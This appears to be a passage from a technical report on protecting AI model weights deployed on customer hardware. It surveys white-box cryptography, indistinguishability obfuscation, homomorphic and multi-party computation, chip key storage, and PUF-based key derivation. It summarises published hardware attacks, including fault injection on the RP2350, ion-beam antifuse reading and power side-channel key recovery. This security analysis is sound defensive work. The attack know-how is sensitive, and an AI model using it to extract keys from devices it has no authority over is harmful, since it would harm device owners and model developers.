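ECDSA is a digital signature method, so the last two contests were about signing keys, which are a harder case. *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks* (Goubin, Rivain and Wang, 2020) reports that 86% of the 2017 entries lasted less than a day. The 2024 result comes from an encyclopedia article, *White box cryptography*, which also reports that the three 2019 survivors were broken 51 days after publication.

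Goubin and colleagues broke those three themselves. Designers had learned to split each sensitive value into random XOR pieces, as a developer can split a stored key. To multiply two split values, the program has to multiply every piece of the first by every piece of the second. An attacker who records which values the program multiplies together can therefore pick out all the pieces of one value and XOR them together. The statistical method then works as before.

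The contest favoured attackers in some ways. They had source code, whereas a commercial product would add more layers of disguise, and designers had to keep their programs reasonably small and fast. But the attackers were competing for points, and someone trying to steal a valuable model would have more reason to persist. The 28-day record is also short compared with the time a model stays useful.

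### What obfuscation theory rules out and allows

Twenty years of broken designs do not prove that a good one is impossible. Theorists have asked more generally whether any method can rewrite a program so that its code reveals only what the program does. In the strictest version of this requirement, someone who holds the code should learn no more than someone who can only send inputs to a remote server that runs the program and read the answers.

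Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can scramble every program so that its code reveals no more than remote access would. Their proof uses a program that contains two random strings, a and b, and a secret. Given the string a, the program outputs b. Given another program as input, it runs that program on a, and if the answer is b, it outputs the secret. Someone with only remote access can't guess a, so they can't write a program that turns a into b. But anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can feed the program to itself and get the secret.

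Nobody would write such a program for ordinary purposes. Barak and colleagues also built artificial encryption schemes that no method can obfuscate, but their proof does not cover AES, which is why Chow and colleagues continued their work. Nobody has shown whether a perfect white-box AES can exist.

Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It requires that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, nobody can tell which of them was obfuscated. An obfuscated program therefore hides its secrets as well as any equivalent program of the original's size could. If some white-box AES of a given size can hide its key, obfuscating a plain AES padded to that size hides the key too, but if none can, iO doesn't help.

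For years, proposals for iO rested on new and doubtful assumptions. In 2021, *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, by Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai, showed how to build it from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied. One is that learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations whose answers contain small mistakes, is hard. A 2022 follow-up did without that assumption and used the other types. These include the hardness of learning parity with noise (LPN), a similar problem in which a fraction of the answers are wrong, and an assumption about elliptic curves that a large quantum computer would break.

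The obfuscated program would run extremely slowly. The theorem guarantees only that running time grows polynomially with the program's size, so it can still be enormous. In the standard construction, the obfuscated program reads its input one bit at a time. At each bit it decrypts a ciphertext to obtain the next one, so it has to carry out an encryption inside a decryption, 128 times for one AES block. White-box AES already takes ten times as long as ordinary AES, and this would take vastly longer for each of the 62.5 billion blocks in a terabyte. The construction shows that strong obfuscation is probably possible, but it is too slow for a developer to protect a model with it.

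#### The 2026 results

In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Aaronson (2026) gives the algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√(log n)) for a problem with n variables. The result matters to indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) because one of its assumptions concerns generators that stretch a short random seed into a longer string, with each output bit depending on only a few seed bits. Finding the seed is a satisfiability problem of the kind the new algorithm solves.

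The assumption survives because it is weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The security proof for iO goes through all possible inputs of the program one at a time, so it needs each problem to be hard for an attacker running in time 2^(n^ε), where ε can be any fixed number above zero. For a seed of a million bits and an ε of one half, the problem must withstand an attack of 2^1,000 steps. The new algorithm would take 2 to the power of several hundred thousand steps. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* notes that the algorithm is subexponential, not polynomial. A much faster algorithm could break the assumption, and the refutation is a reason to trust such assumptions a little less.

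By contrast, Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) showed in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* that LPN with few wrong answers is hard on average if certain problems about error-correcting codes are hard in the worst case. Earlier proofs of this type worked only when nearly half the answers were wrong. The result supports the iO constructions only indirectly, because they use low-noise LPN over numbers larger than single bits.

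### The weights still come out readable

Even a perfect white-box decryptor would output the weights in readable form, and a customer could copy them from memory. Chow and colleagues raised this objection to their own work and answered that continued use on one compromised machine does little damage, whereas a published key lets everyone bypass the protection. That is true for pay television, where the broadcaster keeps sending new programmes, but an attacker who copies a model's weights once from one machine has the whole model.

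White-box code can still stop a thief from sharing the 32-byte key, which is far easier to pass on than a terabyte of weights.

However, the thief can copy the decryption program instead of the key, an attack cryptographers call code lifting. The white-box AES of Chow and colleagues is 770 kilobytes, small enough to email, and decrypts the file on any computer. The external encodings were meant to stop this by making the program take scrambled input and give scrambled output. But the customer's software has to unscramble the output before it can use the weights, so the thief can copy that step too. The developer can at least build a different decryptor for each customer, so that a copy found online can be traced to its source.

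Another approach is to make the decryptor too big to copy easily. In an incompressible cipher, the developer uses a short key to generate a huge table and ships only the table. The table looks random, so nobody without the short key can compress it. One such design uses a table of 2^32 entries of 96 bits each, or 51.5 gigabytes. If decrypting one block takes 64 lookups at unpredictable positions, a thief who has copied a quarter of the table has all the entries needed for a given block with probability (1/4)^64, or 2^−128.

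At one megabyte a second, copying the whole table takes about 14 hours, compared with eleven and a half days for the weights. Decrypting a terabyte takes four trillion random memory accesses, which is over an hour at a billion a second. The copying delay is useful in a data centre, but the owner of a phone or a server can copy the disk. A thief can also still take the decrypted weights with the same effort as before.

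### Scrambling the weights themselves

If decrypted weights are the weak point, a developer can try never to produce them in their normal form. The app stores scrambled weights and either computes with them directly or restores them piece by piece.

On phones, attackers have got past this by using the app's own code. Li and Merchant (2026) describe two attacks in *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI*, a survey of ways to derive keys from existing chips. Ren and colleagues built a method that automatically finds the model in an app and extracts it together with the code that uses it, which is code lifting again, applied to a model. Zhou and colleagues showed that attackers can defeat model obfuscation because the app has to recover the correct model information while it runs.

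A thief can run or retrain some scrambled models without unscrambling them. For example, if a developer shuffles the units in one layer of a neural network and shuffles the connections to the next layer to match, the network still computes exactly the same function.

A stronger version splits the work between a trusted execution environment and an ordinary graphics processor. The trusted execution environment is often too slow or too small for a whole language model, so some designs run only a few light steps inside it and send the large matrix multiplications to the graphics processor. The developer shuffles the rows of each matrix and multiplies them by secret factors before the graphics processor receives it. The trusted execution environment stores the order and the factors, and uses them to correct the result.

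This scheme is weak because multiplying a row by a number changes its length but not its direction. Many commercial models are public models that the developer has trained further, which usually changes each row only slightly. An attacker can compare every scrambled row with every row of the public model. Unrelated rows of 4,096 numbers are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 1/64, while a row and its slightly altered version have a cosine close to 1. The matches reveal the shuffle, and the ratio of lengths in each matched pair gives a good estimate of that row's factor. Researchers presented an attack of this type at USENIX Security in 2025.

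This attack needs a related public model to compare with, so it wouldn't work against a laboratory that trained its model from scratch and never released a version of it. That doesn't make the scrambling strong, because its secret is a list of row positions and factors, hidden by much simpler arithmetic than AES, and the attacker can watch the scrambled computation for as long as the model runs.

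### Computing on weights that stay encrypted

Homomorphic encryption avoids both weaknesses. The developer encrypts the weights with its own key and ships them, and the customer's machine runs the model without decrypting them, so neither the key nor the readable weights are ever on that machine. Much published work on private inference instead aims to hide a user's question from a company that holds the weights in readable form, which doesn't protect a shipped model.

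When a machine computes on weights encrypted under the developer's key, the answer comes out encrypted under the same key. The customer can't be given that key to decrypt the answer, because it also decrypts the weights. The machine therefore has to send every result to the developer for decryption, so the model no longer works offline.

The developer would then see the customer's answers, which is often what the customer wanted to avoid. To prevent this, the customer can add a random number to the encrypted result before sending it, which the encryption allows. The developer decrypts the sum and sends it back, and the customer subtracts the random number. But the developer can't tell what it is decrypting, so a dishonest customer could send pieces of the encrypted weights, masked in the same way, and recover them in readable form. For a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a legitimate result is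 a list of 100,000 scores, or 200 kilobytes at two bytes each. Five million dishonest requests of that size would decrypt the whole terabyte. The developer can limit the number of requests, or demand a mathematical proof that each result came from running the model, which adds more computation to an already very slow process.

Secure multi-party computation splits the weights instead. The developer generates a matrix of random numbers, W₁, and gives it to the customer. It keeps W₂ = W − W₁, where W is the real weight matrix and all arithmetic wraps around at a fixed size. Each share alone is random noise. The customer splits the input x in the same way, and the two sides compute the product together. One standard method uses random values prepared in advance, a matrix B and a vector a, with the product Ba. Both sides hold only shares of these. They reveal W − B and x − a to each other, which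 discloses nothing because B and a are random, and then use

Wx = (W − B)(x − a) + (W − B)a + B(x − a) + Ba

Each side can compute its share of every term on the right. At the end, the developer sends its share of the answer to the customer, who adds the two. Nobody needs a decryption key, and the developer never sees the answer. But the developer's computer has to take part in generating every token, and the steps between the matrix multiplications need a lot of communication. If the customer obtains both shares of the weights, it can reconstruct them.

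Both approaches are slow. Zhu and colleagues reported that homomorphic encryption takes minutes per token even for a small model. PUMA, a three-party system from 2023, took about five minutes per token with the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-7B. If time grows in proportion to size, the 500-billion-parameter model would need about six hours per token. The field moves quickly, so these figures may be out of date. Newer work tries to speed up the matrix multiplications, which make up most of the arithmetic. *Maverick* (2026) delegates them to another machine, and its security analysis is based on a form of LPN.

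Even if the PUMA figure improved a hundredfold, the large model would still take three and a half minutes per token. Such delays could be workable for a small classifier that gives one answer per document, and a hospital that can't send records out might accept them. If a chatbot or coding agent needs the developer's server to take part in every token, the developer would do better to run the whole model there, unless the customer's data has to stay on site.

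## Storing a key in the chip: read-only memory, fuses and antifuses

Software cannot keep a key from the owner of the machine for long, and computing on encrypted weights is too slow. A developer can instead store the root key in memory inside the processor chip, where only the chip's circuits can read it. An attacker must then either open the chip and read the memory with laboratory instruments, or make the working chip reveal the key. Most published attacks use the second method, which is usually cheaper.

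### How a chip holds a bit

Many cheap processors keep their programs in a separate flash chip, because adding flash to the processor takes extra manufacturing steps. Anyone with basic tools can remove the flash chip and copy it, so makers encrypt the program and keep the key on the processor. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) describes the kinds of memory that can hold such a key and how a laboratory reads each one.

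In mask read-only memory (mask ROM), the factory sets each bit by including or leaving out a connection when it makes the chip. This is the cheapest option, and game consoles have used it. Every chip made from the same masks contains the same bits, and nobody can change them later. A laboratory can read the bits by stripping the chip down to the data layer, photographing it and decoding the images with software. Enthusiasts who preserve old video games do this at scale with free tools.

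Fuses let a maker give each chip its own key after manufacture. A metal fuse is a thin link that melts when the chip sends a high current through it. The gap is easy to see under a scanning electron microscope once the layers above it are removed. The gap on a chip from the 1970s was about 700 nanometres wide and visible under an ordinary microscope. A silicide fuse is a strip of silicon with a thin coating of a metal compound. High current pushes the coating to one end, which raises the resistance from about 150 ohms to more than 3,000. The bare patch is also visible under an electron microscope.

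An antifuse starts as an insulator between two conductors. A pulse of roughly six to ten volts punctures the insulator, which lets current flow. Modern antifuses use the insulating layer of an ordinary transistor, so they need no extra manufacturing steps. This layer is only about a nanometre thick, and a scanning electron microscope cannot show the puncture. Suppliers advertised antifuses as virtually impossible to read, and academic work repeated the claim. Zonenberg and colleagues knew of one well-known testing firm that assumed attackers could read flash, ROM and fuses but not antifuses.

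High-security devices instead keep the key in ordinary working memory powered by a battery, which costs more. They can erase the key when they detect tampering, but they lose it if the battery runs out.

### How secure boot uses the key

When a processor with secure boot starts, it first runs code in mask ROM, which nobody can alter. This code copies the firmware from flash into memory on the chip, then checks the maker's digital signature with a public key. It copies the firmware first because an attacker could otherwise swap the flash contents after the check. It also checks the public key by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint, with one stored in the fuses. If both checks pass, the chip runs the firmware. The signed part can be a small program that reads a decryption key from the fuses and decrypts the rest of the firmware into on-chip memory, so the decrypted firmware never leaves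 the chip.

Anyone may read the hash of the public key, but it must be impossible to change. The decryption key must be unreadable from outside the chip. The signature check also protects this key, because only signed code can use it. An attacker who runs unsigned code or reopens the debug port can therefore read the key through the chip's own circuits.

A device that runs an encrypted model can use the same steps, with the wrapping key stored in the fuses. AMD's server processors, for example, derive their keys from a fused seed.

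### Raspberry Pi's first challenge

The RP2350 is a microcontroller (a small computer on one chip) that costs about a dollar. The British company Raspberry Pi released it in August 2024, published the chip's boot code and offered $10,000 to the first person to read a 128-bit secret from its antifuse memory. Nobody succeeded in the first month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to 31 December 2024. It then received four valid entries and paid $20,000 for each, according to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*. It had also hired the security company Hextree, which found another attack. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) describe all five attacks in *Security through Transparency*.

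The chip has several defences against fault injection, which means briefly disturbing a chip so that it skips an instruction or reads a wrong value. Four glitch detectors reset the chip when they sense an abnormal voltage. A redundancy coprocessor adds random delays to critical code and halts the chip if repeated checks disagree. Locks also restrict access to individual pages of the antifuse memory.

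Aedan Cullen attacked the circuit that reads the security settings from antifuse memory at start-up. To detect interference, the circuit also reads a known value, 0x333333, close to each important setting. But the memory has its own power pin, and when its power fails, it can keep returning the last value read. If the power is cut just after the circuit reads the known value, the settings that follow are also read as 0x333333. That value allows debugging and starts the chip's RISC-V cores instead of the Arm cores that secure boot relies on, so Cullen could copy the secret with a debugger.

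Marius Muench attacked the chip's USB loader with a brief voltage dip. The chip has a type of reset that starts the processor at any chosen address without checking a signature, and only signed firmware may request it. The dip made the chip skip an instruction, which turned an ordinary reset into this type, and the chip ran Muench's own code. The detectors did not trigger because Raspberry Pi had calibrated them for the chip's normal clock, and the USB loader uses a slower one.

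Kévin Courdesses ground away part of the package and fired a laser pulse at the back of the chip just before the signature check. The fault made the chip check a genuine signed program and then run a different one. A laser disturbs only a tiny area, so the detectors did not react. IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* points out that a focused laser should be able to bypass a design with only four detectors.

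Hextree used electromagnetic pulses from a small coil above the chip, and the detectors missed these too. Before the chip opens its USB loader, its code locks the protected pages of antifuse memory. Two precisely timed pulses changed the lock value into one that the hardware ignores, so the secret stayed readable. The code computes the value twice and compares the results, but this check did not catch the faults.

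The fifth attack used an ion beam to read the antifuses directly. The table combines Raspberry Pi's list of repairs with cost estimates from *Security Highlight*, an analysis by the chip-testing company Keysight.

| Attack | What failed | Equipment | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power to the antifuse memory | Check on start-up settings | Well under $1,000 | New chip revision |
| Voltage dip during a USB reset | Limit on who may choose the start address | Relatively inexpensive | A fuse setting, or new revision |
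| Laser pulse | Signature check | Under €1,000, home-built | New chip revision |
| Two electromagnetic pulses | Page locks | Pulse generator and coil | Disabling the USB loader, or new revision |
| Ion beam | The antifuses themselves | $400 to $600 an hour, with operator | None in the chip, but owners can store keys differently |

The equipment costs do not include labour. Muench described a project of several months with many dead ends. Once someone has found a voltage attack, though, others can repeat it cheaply. Keysight warns that attackers could build it into a modchip, a small add-on circuit that typically costs less than $100. Laser attacks are harder to repeat this way because someone must open each chip.

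Voltage glitches also work on other kinds of chip. TechRadar's *A 19-year BitLocker PIN crack just became a 20-day job* (2026) describes how researchers at the Technical University of Berlin attacked a Winbond flash chip that uses a secret key to authenticate a counter. With tuned settings, a short glitch made the chip output the key in about a second.

### Reading antifuses with an ion beam

Zonenberg and colleagues at the security company IOActive read the bits without needing to see the punctures. They used passive voltage contrast, which shows where electric charge collects on an exposed circuit. An ion beam scans the memory and deposits positive charge on its contacts. If an antifuse has blown, the charge drains away and the contact looks bright, but if it is intact, the charge stays and the contact looks dark. The difference was large enough for software to read the bits automatically.

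Preparing the chip took about a day, and the imaging took a few hours. The team first needed about three days and two practice chips to work out which physical cell held which bit. Since all RP2350 chips have the same layout, an attacker who knows it can read a key from a single target chip, though this destroys the chip.

Imaging the punctures one by one with a transmission electron microscope would have been far more expensive. A commercial laboratory quoted the team slightly over $3,000 to cut and image each sample, so 256 separate samples would cost about $770,000. Some samples might contain several neighbouring bits, so the team estimated that imaging a 256-bit key would cost more than half a million dollars.

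The RP2350's antifuse memory consists of 24 blocks of 4,096 bits, and the team read one block in about an hour, so reading the entire memory would take about 24 hours. A commercial user at the University of Washington paid $200 an hour for an ion beam and $165 an hour for staff help. At those rates, the 24 hours would cost about $8,800, not counting the day of preparation. Reading a single key should take less time.

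The image shows only the OR of two bits, because two antifuse cells in adjacent rows share each contact. A dark contact means both bits are 0, and a bright one means at least one is 1. This limitation often doesn't help the defender. The chip applies access locks to whole pages of 64 rows, and the two cells in a pair belong to opposite halves of a page. A developer who stores one key in one half will probably leave the other half empty. Empty cells are 0, so the OR is then the key.

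If the other half contains random data, a dark contact still reveals a key bit, but a bright one leaves the bit uncertain. On average, a 256-bit key would keep about 176 bits of uncertainty, which is far too many to guess.

Raspberry Pi recommends a stronger protection called chaffing. The developer stores each 0 as the pair 0,1 and each 1 as 1,0. Every pair then contains exactly one 1, so every contact looks bright and the image does not show which bits are 0 and which are 1.

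An attacker might eventually find a way to read the two cells separately, which would defeat chaffing. Raspberry Pi therefore also recommends storing a much longer random block and computing the key from it with a hash function. If separating one pair took ten minutes of machine time, reading a 256-bit key would take about 43 hours and cost $16,000 at the university's rates. Reading a 4,096-bit block would take 28 days and cost $250,000. The block and its complement would fill 8,192 cells, a twelfth of the chip's memory.

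Hashing also makes reading errors much harder to correct. If an attacker reads a 256-bit key with 1% of bits wrong, two or three bits are likely to be wrong, and trying every correction takes a few million attempts. In a 4,096-bit block, about 41 bits would be wrong. If the attacker does not know which ones, there are more than 2^300 possible corrections. If the images show which 41 bits are doubtful, the number falls to about 2^41, which a computer could try in hours.

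Neither measure helps against someone who gets the chip to read its own memory. A debugger can copy the whole block, and the attacker can then compute the hash, since the function is public.

Zonenberg and colleagues advise designers to assume that an attacker can read any semiconductor memory and to avoid storing valuable, long-lived secrets in it. Giving each device its own key is one way to follow this advice, but it helps much less with a model, because every device decrypts the same weights.

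### Attacking the repaired chip

In July 2025, Raspberry Pi released a repaired revision, A4. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, A4 fixes the four fault attacks but not the antifuse reading. The company changed the chip's wiring layers, which include the mask ROM that holds the boot code, so chips already in use can't get the new boot code through an update. Raspberry Pi withdrew its remaining stock of the old revision, but by then it had sold more than half a million boards with the RP2350.

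In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, Plin (2026) broke the A4 revision of the RP2350 during an internship at Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. The chip stores the setting that disables debugging in eight copies and treats debugging as disabled if at least three of them are set, so changing enough copies would be hard. However, a register, a small piece of working memory, can override the setting while the chip runs, and this register has no backup copies.

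Transistors emit a little infrared light when they switch. Plin made the chip change the register's bits repeatedly, photographed the back of the chip with an infrared camera, and subtracted images taken while different bits changed. Five such comparisons, each taking about 11 hours, narrowed the area to search with a laser. The scan that found the right spots covered 0.006% of the chip's logic area. Laser pulses at two points about 1.7 micrometres apart switched debugging back on.

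At first, this did not reveal the secret, because the firmware had already locked the page of antifuse memory that held it. Plin therefore used a rescue mode that stops the chip before any firmware runs, switched debugging on again and read a 128-bit test secret. Firmware cannot fully prevent the attack, because it isn't running at the time. Plin tested only one chip.

The set-up cost about $250,000, far more than Courdesses' home-built laser, partly because the repairs stopped the cheap published attacks from working on the A4 and partly because of the equipment the commercial laboratory happened to have. A cheaper laser might be enough now that Plin has found the weak spot. Prices have been falling. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser based processor hacking* gives prices of up to $150,000 for commercial laser stations, $10,000 for cheaper but effective ones and about $500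 for an open design.

On a repaired chip, the cheapest published attack depends on how the developer stores the key. If the key is stored unprotected in the antifuses, an attacker can read it with a few thousand dollars of ion beam time. If the developer uses chaffing and a long block, the attacker needs a precise laser or a way to measure the chip while it uses the key.

### The second challenge

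A power side-channel attack recovers a key from measurements of a chip's power consumption. The statistical attacks on white-box software are based on this technique, which was used against smart cards. At the end of July 2025, Raspberry Pi offered $20,000 for a power side-channel attack on the AES software that decrypts RP2350 firmware at start-up. The software splits each sensitive value into random pieces that XOR together to give the original value, a defence that white-box designers also used. It also shuffles the order of operations and adds random delays, which makes recordings of its power consumption hard to compare.

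Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* (2025) extended the deadline to 31 December 2025 after three months without a winner. There was still no winner in January 2026. On 3 February, the company removed the random delays and much of the shuffling, hoping that splitting the values would be enough. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) gives the new deadline as 30 April, later moved to 31 October. In its own tests, the company could tell a key of all zeros from a key of all ones but had found no way to narrow down an unknown key significantly.

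In *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2*, published in November 2026, Tattikota and Immler of Oregon State University report recovering every byte of a 256-bit key, with a median of about 1.1 million recordings. At their speed of 59 recordings a second, that takes a little over five hours. They traced part of the weakness to a shortcut in how the software splits values into three pieces. All 16 bytes of an AES block share the same third piece, so the pieces are not fully independent. They also think Raspberry Pi tested the software with an instrument that was too slow for a chip running at 150 MHz.

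The result does not officially settle the challenge. On 2 September the organisers had told Tattikota and Immler there was no winning submission, and after the deadline they confirmed they had received several. The organisers also wanted all of the pair's software, but the pair refused, partly because nothing would limit how the organisers distributed it. The attack is on the weakened version of the AES software. Tattikota and Immler expect it to work on the full version with some additional processing, but they haven't shown this. They modified the circuit board to get cleaner measurements but did not change the AES code. They used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for major parts of the work, though they say the initial engineering and critical insights had to come from people.

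Decrypting a model gives an attacker many more AES operations to record than decrypting firmware does. The 1.1 million AES blocks in this attack are only about 18 megabytes of data, while a two-gigabyte model on a phone has 125 million blocks. If one content key encrypts all of them, loading the model once involves over a hundred times as many operations as this attack needed. A faster chip with a dedicated AES circuit would be harder to measure and would require faster equipment, but the attacker would rarely lack data.

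A developer can reduce this exposure by giving every megabyte its own content key. Each key then encrypts only 62,500 blocks, and loading the model uses the wrapping key only a few thousand times. This gives the wrapping key less protection if the attacker can feed the chip made-up wrapped keys, because the chip must run AES with the wrapping key before it can reject them.

### What publishing the design bought

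Raspberry Pi paid $80,000 in prizes, plus Hextree's fee, and learned of five attacks within months of releasing the chip. Within a year it had fixed the flaws behind four of them. It also concluded that it had overestimated how well its glitch detectors worked, how hard it was to time several faults, and how much a laser attack would cost. A testing laboratory might have found some of the same problems under a confidential contract, as Hextree did, but other companies would probably not have learned about them.

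IOActive tested its method for reading antifuses on the RP2350 because anyone could buy the chip cheaply, program its antifuses and publish the results without signing a confidentiality agreement. Raspberry Pi licensed the antifuse memory from Synopsys, which supplies many chip makers, and the IOActive team expects the method to work on many other antifuse designs. Makers who had never heard of the challenge could learn from the result that their keys might be readable.

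Publication also helps attackers, especially against chips already sold. Bits and Bytes Security's *Reproducing the RP2350 OTP Power Glitch Attack* (February 2026) described an outsider's attempt to repeat Cullen's attack, which still works on the original revision. When a reader objected that publication helps attackers, Raspberry Pi's chief executive, Eben Upton, agreed that the objection had merit and said the best policy might change as more vulnerable devices came into use. He objected to vendors pretending there was no problem when attackers already knew of a weakness.

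Keeping a design confidential hasn't prevented similar attacks. Microchip does not publish the designs of its secure memory chips, which exist to protect small secrets. In 2020, Olivier Hériveaux of Ledger read a secret from one of these chips with a single laser fault. *Defeating a Secure Element with Multiple Laser Fault Injections* (Hériveaux, 2021) describes how he read the same data from its successor with two faults. In 2022, he found three new weaknesses in a further revision, in which Microchip had changed only the ROM and kept the same vulnerable memory hardware (Hériveaux, 2022, *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element*).

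TROPIC01, a chip with a public design from the Czech company Tropic Square, did better in one respect. Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes using a laser to bypass the signature check and run the team's own firmware. Tropic Square confirmed that all production versions in the field were affected, but the hardware that stores secrets withstood the attack. Although these few cases don't prove that open designs are stronger, they suggest that a chip should protect its keys even from its own firmware, so that bypassing the signature check isn't enough to extract them.

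An unclaimed prize is weak evidence that a design is safe. The AES challenge ran for fifteen months, but Tattikota and Immler started measuring in August 2026 and had a working attack by November. They considered the $20,000 reward below the usual industry rate for the analysis alone. A thief would have a much stronger incentive to go after the weights of a leading model.

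## Deriving the key from a chip's manufacturing variation

A key in fuses or antifuses stays in the chip when the power is off, so a laboratory can spend as long as it needs reading it. A chip can avoid storing a key by computing one at each start from tiny irregularities in its transistors. These irregularities vary randomly from chip to chip, and the factory can neither control nor reproduce them. The circuit that computes the key is called a physical unclonable function, or PUF.

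### A fingerprint in the memory

The most common PUF in early commercial products uses static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast working memory found on nearly every digital chip. An SRAM cell is mainly two inverters connected in a loop. Each inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, so the loop has two stable states, one for each value of a bit. When the power comes on, the cell is briefly in neither state before it settles into one. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues, in *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, explain that slight differences between the transistors of the two inverters decide which one. A given cell therefore tends to start with the same value every time, while the same cell on another chip may start with the opposite value.

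Engineers judge a PUF by counting the positions at which two strings of bits differ, which is the Hamming distance HD. For n cells on chips A and B:

uniqueness = HD(A, B) / n

reliability = HD(A, A′) / n

where A′ is a later reading of chip A. Uniqueness should be close to 50%, because two unrelated random strings agree at half their positions. Reliability, despite its name, should be close to zero. It never quite gets there, because *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) notes that a minority of cells behave randomly, so no two readings are exactly alike. Temperature, supply voltage and ageing add more errors.

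Suppose two chips differ in 48% of their cells and two readings of the same chip differ in 5%. Over 256 cells, that is about 123 differences between chips and 13 between readings. The gap is easily wide enough to tell chips apart, but a reading can't be used directly as an AES key, because decrypting with even one wrong key bit produces garbage.

### Weak and strong PUFs

An SRAM PUF is a weak PUF, meaning that it has very few possible inputs, often just one ("read these cells"). "Weak" refers to the number of inputs, not to security. The chip turns the result into an ordinary key and never reveals it. A strong PUF accepts a huge number of inputs, called challenges, and gives a response to each. There are 2^128 possible 128-bit challenges, so nobody can record every response.

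Strong PUFs mainly identify devices. Before shipping a device, its maker records a few thousand challenges and responses. Later, a server sends one of these challenges and checks the response. The same idea could deliver a key. Li and Merchant describe a design by Shao and colleagues in which the cloud sends only challenges and the chip's PUF turns them back into the keys for the encrypted weights, so no key is sent over the network. This design needs a purpose-built circuit, which existing devices lack.

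### Getting the same key every time

Designers usually turn a weak PUF's noisy reading into an exact key with a fuzzy extractor. *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008) defines this as a method that extracts a nearly uniform random string from noisy input and returns the same string as long as the input stays close to the original.

Delvaux, Gu and colleagues (2015), in *Helper Data Algorithms for PUF-Based Key Generation*, describe the standard construction. During enrolment, which happens once in a secure place such as the factory, the maker reads the response r. It then picks a random codeword w from an error-correcting code and stores

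p = r ⊕ w

This is the helper data, and it can sit in ordinary flash where anyone can read it. At each later start the chip takes a new reading r′, which differs from r by some errors e, and computes

r′ ⊕ p = w ⊕ e

The result is a codeword with a few wrong bits. The chip corrects these to get w, XORs w with p to get r, and hashes r into the key.

In the simplest code, each codeword repeats one random bit seven times. Suppose that bit is 1, so the codeword w is 1111111, and the seven cells read 0110100. The helper data is the XOR of the two, 1001011. If the sixth cell flips the next time the chip starts, the chip reads 0110110, XORs it with the helper data and gets 1111101. Six of the seven bits are 1, so a majority vote recovers the original bit.

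Majority voting fails when at least four of the seven cells are wrong. With 5% errors this happens with probability

35 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95³ + 21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95² + … ≈ 0.00019

or about 2 times in 10,000. A 128-bit key needs 128 such votes and 896 cells, and all the votes must come out right, so about 2.4% of power-ups give a wrong key. A car started twice a day would fail to load its model about 18 times a year. Delvaux and colleagues give one failure in a million as a common limit. They also warn against relying on an average error rate, because some chips have more unstable cells than others, and a customer who got one of those would see far more failures.

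Repeating each bit 19 times instead of 7 meets the limit at a 5% error rate, but takes 2,432 cells. A BCH code, a more efficient error-correcting code that treats many bits together, needs far fewer. Delvaux and colleagues consider one with 511-bit codewords that carries 148 random bits and corrects up to 53 errors. At a 5% error rate, a reading contains about 26 errors on average, and more than 53 occur in about 3 of every 10 million readings.

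Another approach is to discard unstable cells during enrolment. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) selects cells stable enough that a code correcting a single error is sufficient. This saves computation on a tiny battery-less sensor, but Delvaux and colleagues showed that discarding unstable cells worsens any imbalance between zeros and ones.

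### What the helper data gives away

An imbalance matters because the helper data is public. In the repetition code, an attacker can use it to work out that the seven cells read either 0110100 or its opposite, 1001011. If cells start as 0 and 1 equally often, both are equally likely, so the attacker has learned nothing about the random bit. If 60% of cells start as 1, the version with more ones is more likely, and guessing it is right about 71% of the time across many groups of seven cells.

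The usual measure of the remaining secrecy is min-entropy, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the attacker's best guess is right. Here it is about 0.49 bits for each random bit, so 128 random bits contain only 63 bits of secrecy. More repetition makes the key more reliable but reduces its secrecy further. With 19 repeats, the best guess is right 81% of the time, and the 128-bit key retains about 38 bits of secrecy, few enough to worry about.

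With the BCH code, the helper data discloses at most 511 − 148 = 363 bits. If the cells were perfectly random, 148 bits of entropy would remain. If 55% of them start as 1, the 511 cells contain about 441 bits of min-entropy, and the guaranteed remainder drops to 78. Delvaux and colleagues found this kind of bound too pessimistic, particularly for repetition codes, but a careful designer has little else to rely on. The designer can compensate by using more cells and letting the hash concentrate the remaining entropy. Four blocks would guarantee about 311 bits, enough for a 256-bit key, and would need only 2,044 cells, or about 256 bytes of memory.

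A good PUF key therefore needs few resources, provided that somebody has calculated the remaining entropy with the right bias. Frisch, Wilde and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Approach to Estimate the Min-Entropy in PUFs*, point out that the only PUF standard at the time tested the raw response and did not consider helper data leakage. They also found that correlations between neighbouring bits reduce the remaining secrecy, an effect that simple formulas for bias miss. Maes, van der Leest and colleagues (2015), in *Secure Key Generation from Biased PUFs*, warned that if the entropy gets too low, an attacker can attack the key using only the public data.

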